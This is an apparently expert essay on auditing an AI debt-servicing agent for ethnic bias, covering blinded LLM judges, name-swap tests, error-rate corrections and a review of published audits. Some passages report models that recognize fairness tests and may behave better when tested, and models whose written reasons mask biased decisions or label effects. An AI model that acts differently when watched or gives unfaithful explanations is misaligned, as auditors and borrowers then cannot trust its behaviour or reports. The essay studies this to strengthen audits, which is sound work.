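Model judges react to irrelevant labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers with made-up labels for source and date. Both models favored answers labeled as new, and preferred answers labeled "expert" to those labeled "human". Their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels, so reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to detect this bias.

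*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends this method to labels for the writer's ethnicity, age and gender. An auditor can adapt it by putting different borrowers' names on the same message and counting how often the judge's code changes. The auditor then compares this with how often the code changes when the judge codes an identical message twice.

Telling a judge which group received each reply can also make it oversensitive. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at first in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of its own models. Their judge labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem.

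Human raters also need blinding. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), 500 people judged which of two disparities in AI agents' decisions more deserved review. Some participants dismissed disparities that matched their own stereotypes. On repeated comparisons, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Two researchers who sorted the agents' choices into defined categories, such as digital or analog, agreed 83.8% of the time. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that raters should answer narrow questions about the text and never judge whether a message seems fair.

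The auditor can blind the messages by looking up each borrower's name, address and account number in the servicer's records and replacing them with neutral placeholders wherever they appear in the messages. This is safer than using a program that guesses which words are names, since it may do worse on less common ones. Someone should then check the messages for remaining clues, such as a relative's name or a mention of a mosque. The judge should receive the message without the borrower's file, but it needs the amounts and dates to check accuracy, and the auditor can supply those separately.

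Alexander and colleagues also had two researchers read scenarios without knowing which attribute was being tested. When both guessed it, the team reviewed the scenario for clues. An auditor can ask raters to guess the borrower's ethnicity from a blinded message. If they guess correctly more often than chance, either the blinding has failed or the agent writes differently to the two groups.

Blinding can't hide the language of a message. Translating the Spanish messages would hide it, but a translation might soften a threat or leave out the plan. Bilingual raters should code a sample of the originals, and the auditor should measure the judge's errors in each language.

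### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues ran an early large audit of this kind. They collected 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users, sorted them into 66 tasks such as writing a cover letter, and generated new replies as if the users had other names. They tested six models. GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs, once in each order, because a judge may favor whichever reply comes first.

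Because replies vary between runs, some pairs look biased by chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of mentioning the hardship plan to any borrower, it would tell Larson but not Vega in about a quarter of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter. The OpenAI team therefore subtracted the reverse cases and reported the net rate.

On randomly chosen chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest in story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. This is weak evidence about servicing agents because none of the study's nine subject areas was personal finance, and the study covered only the first reply in English-language chats.

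OpenAI still runs a version of the test. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes more than 600 prompts chosen to provoke bias, on which the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6. Both times, it compared only male and female names and still used GPT-4o as the judge.

In the original study, GPT-4o was much less reliable at rating differences by race than by gender. Eloundou and colleagues found that the correlation between its ratings and average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. An auditor who relied on the gender figure when comparing Vega with Larson would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's reliability. Judges from other developers were not much better overall,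 though the largest Llama model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.48 when judging which reply used simpler language, which is another reason to put the substance of replies ahead of their style.

### Measuring the judge's errors in each group

Suppose the agent treats two groups identically and mentions the plan in 700 of 1,000 messages to each. The judge has no false positives, but it misses 5% of the mentions in the first group and 10% in the second, perhaps because more of the second group's messages are in Spanish. It therefore counts 665 mentions in the first group and 630 in the second. Although the judge codes almost 95% of all the messages correctly, the audit reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points (66.5% versus 63%) that doesn't exist.

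More data makes this worse, because chance could explain the 3.5-point gap with 1,000 messages per group, but the same false gap would look conclusive with 8,000. Uneven errors can also hide a real gap. If the true rates were 70% and 66.3%, and the judge missed 10% of mentions in the first group and 5% in the second, the measured rate would be about 63% in both groups.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the true rate in a group, *m* the share of real mentions that the judge misses and *f* the share of other messages that it wrongly counts, then

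measured rate = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If *m* and *f* are the same in both groups, the judge's errors cannot create a gap where none exists, but they will shrink a real one. For example, if the judge misses 10% of mentions in both groups and records no false ones, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 18.

Crayton tested an automatic scorer on chatbot replies to six kinds of prompt. The scorer had a high overall score of 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On matched cases, it found a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference rater found a 2.3-point difference. Because the reference rater was another language model and the samples were too small to establish that the false-positive rates truly differed, the study is better as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of how often scorer errors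 distort comparisons between prompts.

To check a judge, the auditor draws a random sample of messages from each group and has two blinded people code them independently. The percentage of messages they agree on can overstate their reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. If each says yes 70% of the time at random, they will agree on 58% of messages. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If raters with the same 70% yes rate agree on 90% of messages, their kappa is (90 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.76. After the raters settle their disagreements, the auditor compares the judge's codes with theirs and reports, for each group, how often the judge missed a mention or recorded one that wasn't there.

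The samples need to be fairly large. Reliably telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 430 messages per group that mention the plan, or roughly 620 messages per group if 70% of them mention it. The samples should also consist of ordinary messages. A separate batch of difficult ones is useful for finding failures, but it would give a misleading estimate of the judge's usual error rate.

Raters may reasonably disagree about threat and warmth, and a judge's ratings could match those of some groups more closely than others. The evidence for this is weak. On one dataset in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model's labels differed from Black raters' labels 38% of the time and from other groups' labels 23% to 30% of the time, but none of the study's 21 tests for such differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing.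 *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found small differences that varied across datasets. A mixed panel of raters is still a cheap precaution.

Once the auditor knows the error rates, the formula can run in reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction, which in this notation is

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

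In the example, dividing 66.5% by 0.95 and 63% by 0.90 gives 70% for both groups, which removes the false gap. The correction has to use each group's own error rates. Applying the average miss rate of 7.5% to both groups would widen the false gap to 3.8 points.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. With just 48 checked replies per prompt, one of Crayton's corrected differences was 3.2 points, with an uncertainty interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton prefers to have raters code matched cases from both sides of the comparison where that is affordable. A name-swap test already produces such cases.

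### Correcting for many outcomes

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Auditors conventionally call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. If an auditor tests eleven independent outcomes this way and the agent treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

Naming a primary outcome also helps here, because a single planned test can keep the full 5% threshold. The other ten outcomes need a stricter one. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.005. Holm's method is slightly less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

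Suppose the three smallest of ten p-values are 0.003 for delay, 0.008 for warmth and 0.03 for length, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, all three would count as findings at the 0.05 level. Under Holm's method only delay remains, since 0.008 is above 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, would keep both delay and warmth, because its limit for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/10, or 0.01. This looser standard is appropriate when searching for problems to investigate, but a claim that a particular gap exists should rest on Holm's method.

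Comparing several groups also increases the number of tests. Comparing Hispanic, Black and Asian borrowers with white borrowers on the primary outcome takes three tests, and the auditor has to decide which tests to correct together for multiple comparisons. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which covered 17 models, no difference remained statistically significant after a correction across the whole study. A few remained significant when the correction covered one model at a time, and those favored Black patients.

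An auditor who keeps rewording the judge's instructions until a gap appears or disappears also has to report every attempt. Alexander and colleagues let a model rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant disparity, and they did not adjust their p-values for the extra tries. That was reasonable because their study aimed to collect examples and made no claim about how common they are.

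## Testing an agent with swapped names and other cues

The name-swap test comes from experiments on employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious job applications with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than equally good ones with Black-sounding names. An employer would notice getting the same application twice under different names, but a servicing agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, so an auditor can give it both versions and compare the results directly.

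### Running the test

The auditor starts by copying real files from the 40,000 late accounts, because invented files lack the untidy notes and odd histories of real ones. A random sample shows the average effect across the portfolio. But if the agent mentions the hardship plan in nearly every file, changing the name can rarely change the outcome, so a separate batch of borderline files is also useful. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had models make hiring, lending and medical decisions on files that differed only in the name. One model approved 94% of the loan applications written to be borderline, so its lack of a racial gap in lending was weak evidence of equal treatment.

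Next, the auditor finds every place where the cue appears. Marisol Vega's name is in the account record, her email address, the greeting of each earlier message and perhaps a note about a call from her brother. If the auditor misses one, the Emily Larson version contains both names. Files with few other signals of ethnicity work best, since an Emily Larson whose past messages are all in Spanish looks odd.

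Everything else in the test should match the agent that writes to borrowers, including the model version, instructions, templates, tools and settings. The tools should return recorded answers so that no test run sends a letter or grants an extension. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a clinical agent. The lab results the agent received depended on the case and the tests it ordered, never on the patient's race or sex. An agent may still look up the payment history for Larson and not for Vega. The auditor should leave that difference in, because it is one of the ways the name affects the message.

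Each run needs a fresh session, and the auditor should shuffle the runs so that both names are spread over the same hours. Vendors can update a hosted model without notice. If all the Larson runs came on Monday and all the Vega runs on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like discrimination. The instructions must also stay identical. In a pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues had to reissue one prompt after a refusal and added some explanation only for the reference patient, which spoiled two of their six outcomes.

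After blinded coding, the auditor compares the messages within each pair. Suppose the agent processes 870 files once under each name. In 783 pairs, both messages mention the plan or neither does. In 57 of the other 87, only the Larson message mentions it, and in 30 only the Vega message does. If the name made no difference, each of those 87 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 57 to 30 would occur about once in 200 tests (McNemar's test). The estimated gap in mention rates is (57 − 30) / 870, or 3.1 percentage points.

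### Choosing names

One pair of names cannot represent two ethnic groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* used two names for each combination of race and sex, and one model seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of the difference came from one white man's name, Greg Baker, and it almost disappeared when the comparison used the other, Todd Walsh. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used five names per combination, taken from a database of how people perceive each name.

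An auditor who compiles a new list should ask a panel what ethnicity, social class, age and birthplace each name suggests, and how familiar it is. In a check by Morla and colleagues, ten people and four models identified the intended race of every name, but their impressions of class closely followed race. One model also judged the Hispanic names to be immigrants' names in 70% of ratings and another did so in 100%, compared with at most 10% for Black and white names. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) also lists age and region among the things a name can signal, and controls for how common each name is.

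The lists should therefore overlap in perceived class, with some white names the panel ranks low and some Hispanic names it ranks high. The auditor can also mix first names and surnames, running the file as Emily Vega and as Marisol Larson, to see which part of the name has the effect.

It also helps to check whether the model picks up the cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess users' race. Given first names common among Black Americans, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. A test with such names might find no difference in treatment because the signal was weak. But a model that guesses wrong may still treat users differently. OLMo 2 never guessed that users writing in African American English were Black, yet the dialect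 changed its advice more than it changed any other model's.

### When to change something else

Cues other than names can produce different results. When Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, past conversations and stated identity, the direction of the racial gap measured with a single cue differed from the majority result in roughly a third of cases. They recommend using several cues and reporting the results for each separately, since an average could hide opposite effects.

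An address is worth testing if the agent chooses contact channels or times based on location. The two addresses in a test pair should be in the same state, so that the same laws and notices apply, and in neighborhoods with similar incomes but different ethnic makeup. If the incomes differ, the test may only detect a response to poverty.

Changing the preferred language changes the agent's task, since it now has to write in Spanish, perhaps from another template. A gap would show that Spanish speakers get worse service, which matters in itself after the Synchrony case, but it would not show whether the agent reacts to ethnicity. Testing both names, Larson and Vega, in both English and Spanish can distinguish the two effects. If both women lose the plan in Spanish, the language is responsible. If Vega also loses it in English and Larson doesn't, the name has an effect too. *Dialect vs Demographics*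 (2026) uses a similar crossed design to separate the effect of writing in a dialect from that of stating an identity.

Dialect is harder to isolate because the auditor has to rewrite the borrower's own words. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate prompts into African American English and had a native speaker check the translations. The translations also had a lower reading level, and reading level was associated with the models' answers in all nine combinations of model and task. A dialect test therefore needs a control version in standard English that is as short and informal as the dialect version. For Vega's "I can no pay all this month", the control might be "can't pay it all this month".

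Staff notes need a separate test. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt named someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. The note in Vega's file, "hard to understand on phone", is a similar label. Running the file with and without those words would show how they affect the agent's response.

Subtler cues than names can also affect a model's decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and some models' decisions changed. An employer or church mentioned in a loan file could have the same effect.

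### Testing whole conversations

A test of only first messages misses what happens after a borrower replies. Suppose the agent tells Larson about the plan, and she asks how to apply. It doesn't tell Vega about the plan. She says she can't pay, and the agent logs a refusal. Its next message to Vega mentions repossession. By then the two borrowers' files differ, so the harsher message looks justified.

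Later turns can also reveal differences where the first answers were identical. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) took cases in which models had refused every speaker, then challenged the refusal for four more turns. How readily the models reversed the refusal depended on the speaker's apparent age and sex. The equivalent here is a borrower who asks again after being refused. Differences do not always grow over a conversation, however. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found that bias varied between turns and sometimes returned after an unbiased reply. The outcomes to compare are therefore whether the agent has told the borrower about the plan by the end of the conversation, and how many turns it took.

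Using a fixed script for the borrower keeps the two conversations comparable, but it fails when the agent asks a question the script doesn't answer. The usual alternative is to have a second language model play the borrower, but it is a mediocre substitute for a real person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a retail service agent with both simulated and real customers. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. They also predicted the agent's success rate less accurately for some groups, with an average error of 20 points for Black speakers of African American English and 12 for white speakers of standard English.

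An auditor can reduce these problems by giving the simulated borrower only the facts of the case and replacing the name in the agent's messages with a placeholder before the simulator reads them. Otherwise, a model playing "Marisol Vega" might act out a stereotype, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the result to the agent. Repeating the test with two or three simulators shows how much the results depend on the simulator. A small trial with real people, including speakers of the relevant dialects, shows how far to trust any of the simulators.

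If the conversations diverge, the auditor can find out where by using what Morla and colleagues call trace replay. The auditor takes the Larson conversation up to the third turn, changes the name throughout, and lets the agent continue. If the fourth message is now worse, the name still has an effect at that point. If it isn't, the gap came from the earlier turns.

### How many files and how many names

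Suppose the smallest gap that matters is three points, with the agent mentioning the plan to 70% of one group and 67% of the other. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test has an 80% chance of giving a statistically significant result. If each group had its own separate files, the number of messages needed per group would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750.

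The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. The bracketed term with the percentages measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary.

Using the same files for both names removes the variation between borrowers. What remains depends on *d*, the share of pairs in which the two messages disagree:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / 0.03².

If a tenth of the pairs disagree, about 870 pairs are enough.

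Whether a tenth is realistic depends on how consistent the agent is. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran a clinical agent on identical files and found that its decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, a rate they call the instability floor. The floor ranged from 2.2% to 17.9% depending on the decision, and the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. An agent that mentioned the plan at random, with about the same 70% chance for every file, would disagree with itself in over 40% of pairs, and pairing would save nothing. The auditor should therefore first estimate the floor for each outcome, using more than a handful of files. Bellibatlu and colleagues got 13.6% instead of 8.7% when they used only four cases.

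The choice of names adds uncertainty if the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about Hispanic names in general. Suppose the true mention rates for different names within a group have a standard deviation of two points. With five names per group, the random choice of names alone gives the gap between groups a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. To detect a three-point gap with 80% power, the total standard error can be at most 3 / 2.8, or about 1.1 points, so five names per group are too few no matter how many files the auditor uses.

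| Share of pairs that disagree | Names per group | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Conclusion limited to the names tested | 870 |
| 20% | Conclusion limited to the names tested | 1,740 |
| 43% | Conclusion limited to the names tested | 3,750 |
| 10% | 20 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 10 | 2,870 |
| 10% | 5 | No number is enough |

Two points may be pessimistic, since Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no variation between names within a group. But an auditor can't know this beforehand, and using more names requires no extra resources.

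Adding a new file is more useful than repeating the same one. Repeats average out the agent's randomness, but they cannot show how it would treat other borrowers. One set in the pain study had only six cases, so with each case treated as one observation, the p-value could not fall below 0.031, however many times the cases were run. Repeats are still necessary to measure the floor and to support any claim about one borrower. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 files with three runs each over 50 files with two, because the cost and power are nearly the same and the third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

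Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which changing the name changed the outcome, but it is a poor measure of small effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a given file, the expected flip rate is the average of the two names' floors plus the square of the name's effect. If the agent tells Larson 70% of the time and Vega 60%, the floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%, so a ten-point disadvantage adds only one point. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence of equal treatment, and the auditor should look at which name did worse in the pairs with different outcomes.

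Comparing several groups at once also makes it easy to mistake noise for a disparity. With six groups, the gap between the highest and lowest average score will be about 2.25 times the typical difference between two runs, even if names have no effect. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft. They now shuffle the group labels within each set of matched files thousands of times and count how often the range of group averages is at least as wide as in the real data.

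The test should use the same temperature setting as the servicer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely next word, but this does not always remove the randomness. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, three of four models run on their own computer became fully consistent, but a model hosted by an outside company still varied. A temperature of zero also changes what the auditor is testing. If a name lowers the chance of mentioning the plan from 51% to 49%, an agent that picks the likelier option will switch from always mentioning it to never mentioning it, while one that samples at random will barely change.

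### What can go wrong

A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received and asked in a separate session what the requests were for. The models described requests containing one application under four names as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 0% for requests containing a single application. A servicing agent normally reads one file at a time, so this risk is lower, but invented phone numbers or suspiciously tidy files could still reveal the test. The question about a request's purpose should be open-ended, because when the models were offered a list that included "a test of fairness", they chose that answer for 74% of requests that contained no demographic comparison.

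Some agents also rank accounts, for instance to decide whom an employee should call first. Showing an agent otherwise identical files side by side is useless for testing these rankings, because the models in the same study tied every such set, including sets in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. A result of 100% ties therefore shows that the model detected the matching files and is not evidence that it ignores ethnicity. Each group also has to appear equally often in each list position, because the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a rank, which is at least comparable to the largest demographic effect.

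The two groups of names can end up attached to different files by accident. In one check, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and found what looked like a large penalty for Black names, 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But their schedule for assigning names had given Black applicants weaker applications. When they compared only applications that appeared under both groups' names, the penalty fell to 0.01. The simplest way to guard against this is to tabulate how often each file appears under each group's names before anyone looks at the results.

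Dropping failed runs can also bias the comparison, because it hides whether the agent refuses tasks or returns empty messages more often for one group. The auditor should count failures by group and treat a missing message as one that doesn't mention the plan.

The most serious mistake is to test something simpler than the deployed agent. Karvonen and Marks started with hiring prompts on which models showed little bias, then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, and the models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations for the biased decisions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that the wording of a job advertisement alone could change how models scored candidates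 of different races and sexes. A servicer's instruction to "prioritize reliable payers" might have a similar effect, which a test with a generic prompt would miss.

### Checking that the test can find a gap

An audit may find no difference because the agent is fair or because the test is weak. Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial or gender gap that remained after correction, and they used four safeguards to distinguish between these explanations.

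They planted disparities of known size in their data and checked whether the analysis recovered them. The analysis found the larger ones but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. In the servicer's audit, someone other than the analyst could remove the plan from 30 of every 700 Vega drafts that mention it before the drafts are coded. This creates a gap of three percentage points in how often messages mention the plan. If the finished analysis misses it, the audit cannot rule out a real gap of that size. The planted gap should be as small as the one in dispute, since finding a 20-point gap shows little about whether the analysis can find a three-point one.

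They also disguised the comparison by having models rank four applications of different quality instead of identical ones. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level. No single request looked like a test, but the average across requests still showed the effect of race. An auditor needs this design for agents that rank accounts, and a version of it for agents that remember earlier sessions, so that those agents never see the same file under two names.

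To check for false alarms, the auditor divides the white names into two arbitrary placebo groups and runs the same analysis. The agent should treat borrowers named Larson and Baker no differently from those named Walsh and Miller. The auditor repeats this with many different splits. If more than about 5% of them produce significant gaps, the analysis overstates the certainty of its results, perhaps because it treats repeated runs of one file as separate borrowers.

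The last safeguard is an equivalence margin, the largest gap the auditor is willing to call negligible. Failing to find a significant gap doesn't show that there is none, so a claim of equivalence requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within the margin. With 870 pairs, of which a tenth disagree, the interval extends about 1.8 points on either side of the estimate. An estimated gap of 0.5 points gives a range of −1.3 to 2.3, which fits within a three-point margin. A gap of 1.5 points gives −0.3 to 3.3. That gap is not statistically significant, but its interval extends beyond the margin, so the right conclusion is that the test was too small.

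The auditor should record the margin and its justification in the dated document. If 8,000 of the borrowers are Hispanic, a three-point gap means 240 fewer of them hear about the plan. A statistical margin doesn't make it legal to treat those people differently.

### The objection that a name is not race

A name-swap test measures the causal effect of a name on one agent's messages, given particular files and settings. Critics point out that this differs from the effect of ethnicity, because Marisol Vega's name may also suggest a social class, a generation or a foreign birthplace, and no list of names can remove all of those associations. Morla and colleagues accept the criticism and describe their results as responses to everything a name conveys. Tonneau and colleagues go further and argue that models respond to particular signals in text and have no stable, measurable reaction to a racial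 group.

One reply is that the agent never meets the borrower and can only react to signals. Borrowers named Vega who are denied a hardship plan because of their name's associations are harmed, even if the agent was reacting to class. This establishes harm but not what kind of legal claim it supports. Class is not a protected attribute, so a servicer could argue that an agent that reacts to class is applying a neutral criterion. That argument is weaker if the agent is reacting to perceived foreignness, because national origin is protected.

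The auditor can also test rival explanations. If borrowers with white names associated with a lower class are treated as well as those with other white names, class probably isn't the cause. If changing the address or stating the borrower's ethnicity produces the same drop as changing the name, the common cause is most likely ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks found more direct evidence by looking inside open models. They used unrelated prompts to identify the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white people, then neutralized it. The bias linked to applicants' colleges fell sharply, which suggests the models hadn't been reacting only to the colleges' prestige. This method requires access to a model's internal workings, which a servicer that rents an agent from a vendor usually doesn't have.

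These checks can make a finding of unequal treatment quite strong, but the auditor should still describe it precisely, as in "Hispanic names lowered the rate by three points, and names matched for class did not". The objection weakens a finding of equal treatment more, because that finding covers only how the agent responds to names.

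## What tests of language models have found so far

Published audits of language models have found anything from no measurable racial gap to gaps of more than 20 percentage points. They measured different things, and few had a model write to a customer. An older experiment on people who answered borrowers' emails gives a sense of how large a gap to expect.

### How human loan officers answered borrowers

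*Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (Hanson, Hawley and colleagues, 2016) tested 5,181 American mortgage loan officers in spring 2012. Each officer received two emails, a week apart, from men asking about a home loan. The wording varied, and the senders had names given almost exclusively to white or to Black children. Some emails mentioned a credit score.

Officers answered 68.3% of the emails from white names and 65.7% of those from Black names, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. In a stricter comparison of only the 3,882 officers who heard from one client of each race, 17.9% answered only the white client and 16.1% answered only the Black client, a net difference of 1.8 percentage points (p = 0.057). About a third of these officers therefore treated the two clients differently, but the net difference was small because nearly as many answered only the Black client as answered only the white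 client. The team estimated that a Black name reduced the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

The gap was clearest after the first reply. Officers sent a follow-up to 6.9% of white clients and 5.2% of Black clients, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also took about an hour longer to answer Black clients, though the evidence for this was weaker. When the team compared 1,932 pairs of replies without knowing which client had received which, they preferred the white client's reply in 22.7% of pairs and the Black client's in 20.0%. They cited extra detail more often when they preferred the white client's reply, but cited friendliness about equally often for both groups. Outside reviewers showed a similar overall preference, but the difference in how often they cited detail was small enough to be due to chance.

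In *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?*, Hanson, Hawley and Martin matched the experiment to loan records and found that lenders' net gap in replies was unrelated to the probability that their Black borrowers had high-cost loans. Similarly, an auditor who finds that an agent leaves out the hardship plan more often for one group has shown that the groups receive unequal information, but would need later account records to determine whether those borrowers lost more cars.

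### The audits of 2024

Several early audits of chat models found bias. Haim and colleagues (2024) used 42 prompt templates to ask models for advice about people with different names. People whose names are associated with racial minorities and women got worse outcomes, and those with names associated with Black women got the worst, according to the literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* The same review describes an audit in which models wrote hiring emails that favored white over Hispanic applicants, although the pattern depended heavily on the prompt.

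Bowen and colleagues (2024) built 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real records, stated each applicant's race, varied the credit score and had GPT-4 Turbo assess them. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in the Reasons* that Bowen's team found measurable racial disparities, but point out that lenders' software rarely receives such direct statements of race.

To test for dialect bias, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed models, including GPT-4, pairs of tweets, one in African American English and the other a version in standard English, and asked about the writer's character, likely job and deserved criminal sentence. The models linked African American English to worse traits, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the paid workers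 who rewrote the tweets in standard English also made them more formal and often removed swearing, so part of the effect may come from profanity.

Newer models seem less affected by names than by dialect. The large name tests of 2026 mostly found no gap, but Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect still changed models' advice. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so Hofmann's results are weak evidence of how strong the dialect effect would be in a current model.

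### Scores, decisions and classifications

In the most careful recent test of whether applicants' names affect models' decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants (confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2). That rules out a hiring gap as large as the gap in human loan officers' decisions, at least for those models and prompts.

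The ranking results were less certain. Being listed first produced a gain of 0.11 positions, at least about as large as any demographic effect. In lending, the study could have missed a penalty smaller than about 0.13 positions. It also used only 12 underlying profiles for each kind of decision, which is a small base for conclusions about other files.

Tests of medical decisions produced a similar result. The pain study made 1,386 comparisons across 24 combinations of model and settings, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a set of cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected decisions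 far more than the patient did. The reference patient, a white man, received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

Names had a much larger effect when the task was to judge whether money came from abroad. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions that mortgage staff ask about bank statements. They added deposits from people and companies with English and non-English names, then asked which deposits could have come from abroad. The models picked out 15.7% of deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. The figure was 46.4% for Spanish and French names and 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. It fell to 52.9% when names in that last group were written in the Latin alphabet.

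The question was worded to allow guesses, because it was about what *could* be foreign, and an unfamiliar script is some evidence of that. But a name is poor evidence of where money came from in a country where millions of people have Spanish surnames. If Marisol Vega's brother made a payment on her car loan and an agent flagged it as a foreign transfer, the payment might post late, and she could receive a message about a debt her family had already paid.

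### Real mortgage applications in different neighborhoods

Agarwal and colleagues found much larger gaps in lending than Vohra and Ravikiran did. They took real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They presented each application twice, once with its original neighborhood and once with a mostly white neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. They tested 8,373 pairs on four models with four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 decisions.

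Three of the four models denied the original version clearly more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for a version of Llama trained further on financial text, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5. The fourth model, Mistral, had an average gap of 0.6 points. Llama 3.1 had the largest single gap, for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. It denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications in white neighborhoods.

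Mistral's reasons for denial differed more by neighborhood than its decisions did. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the white-neighborhood version. It chose the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-neighborhood versions. An applicant can do little about "Other", whereas a reason such as income or debt may point to an error they can correct. The Llama models cited inadequate collateral more often in minority neighborhoods, even though the ratio of loan to home value was identical. The finance-trained Llama model also cited credit history more often in some minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

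Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help:

| Instruction added | Llama 3.1 gap | Qwen2.5 gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Be fair and follow ECOA | Not among the results singled out | 6.8 points |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 points | 4.6 points |
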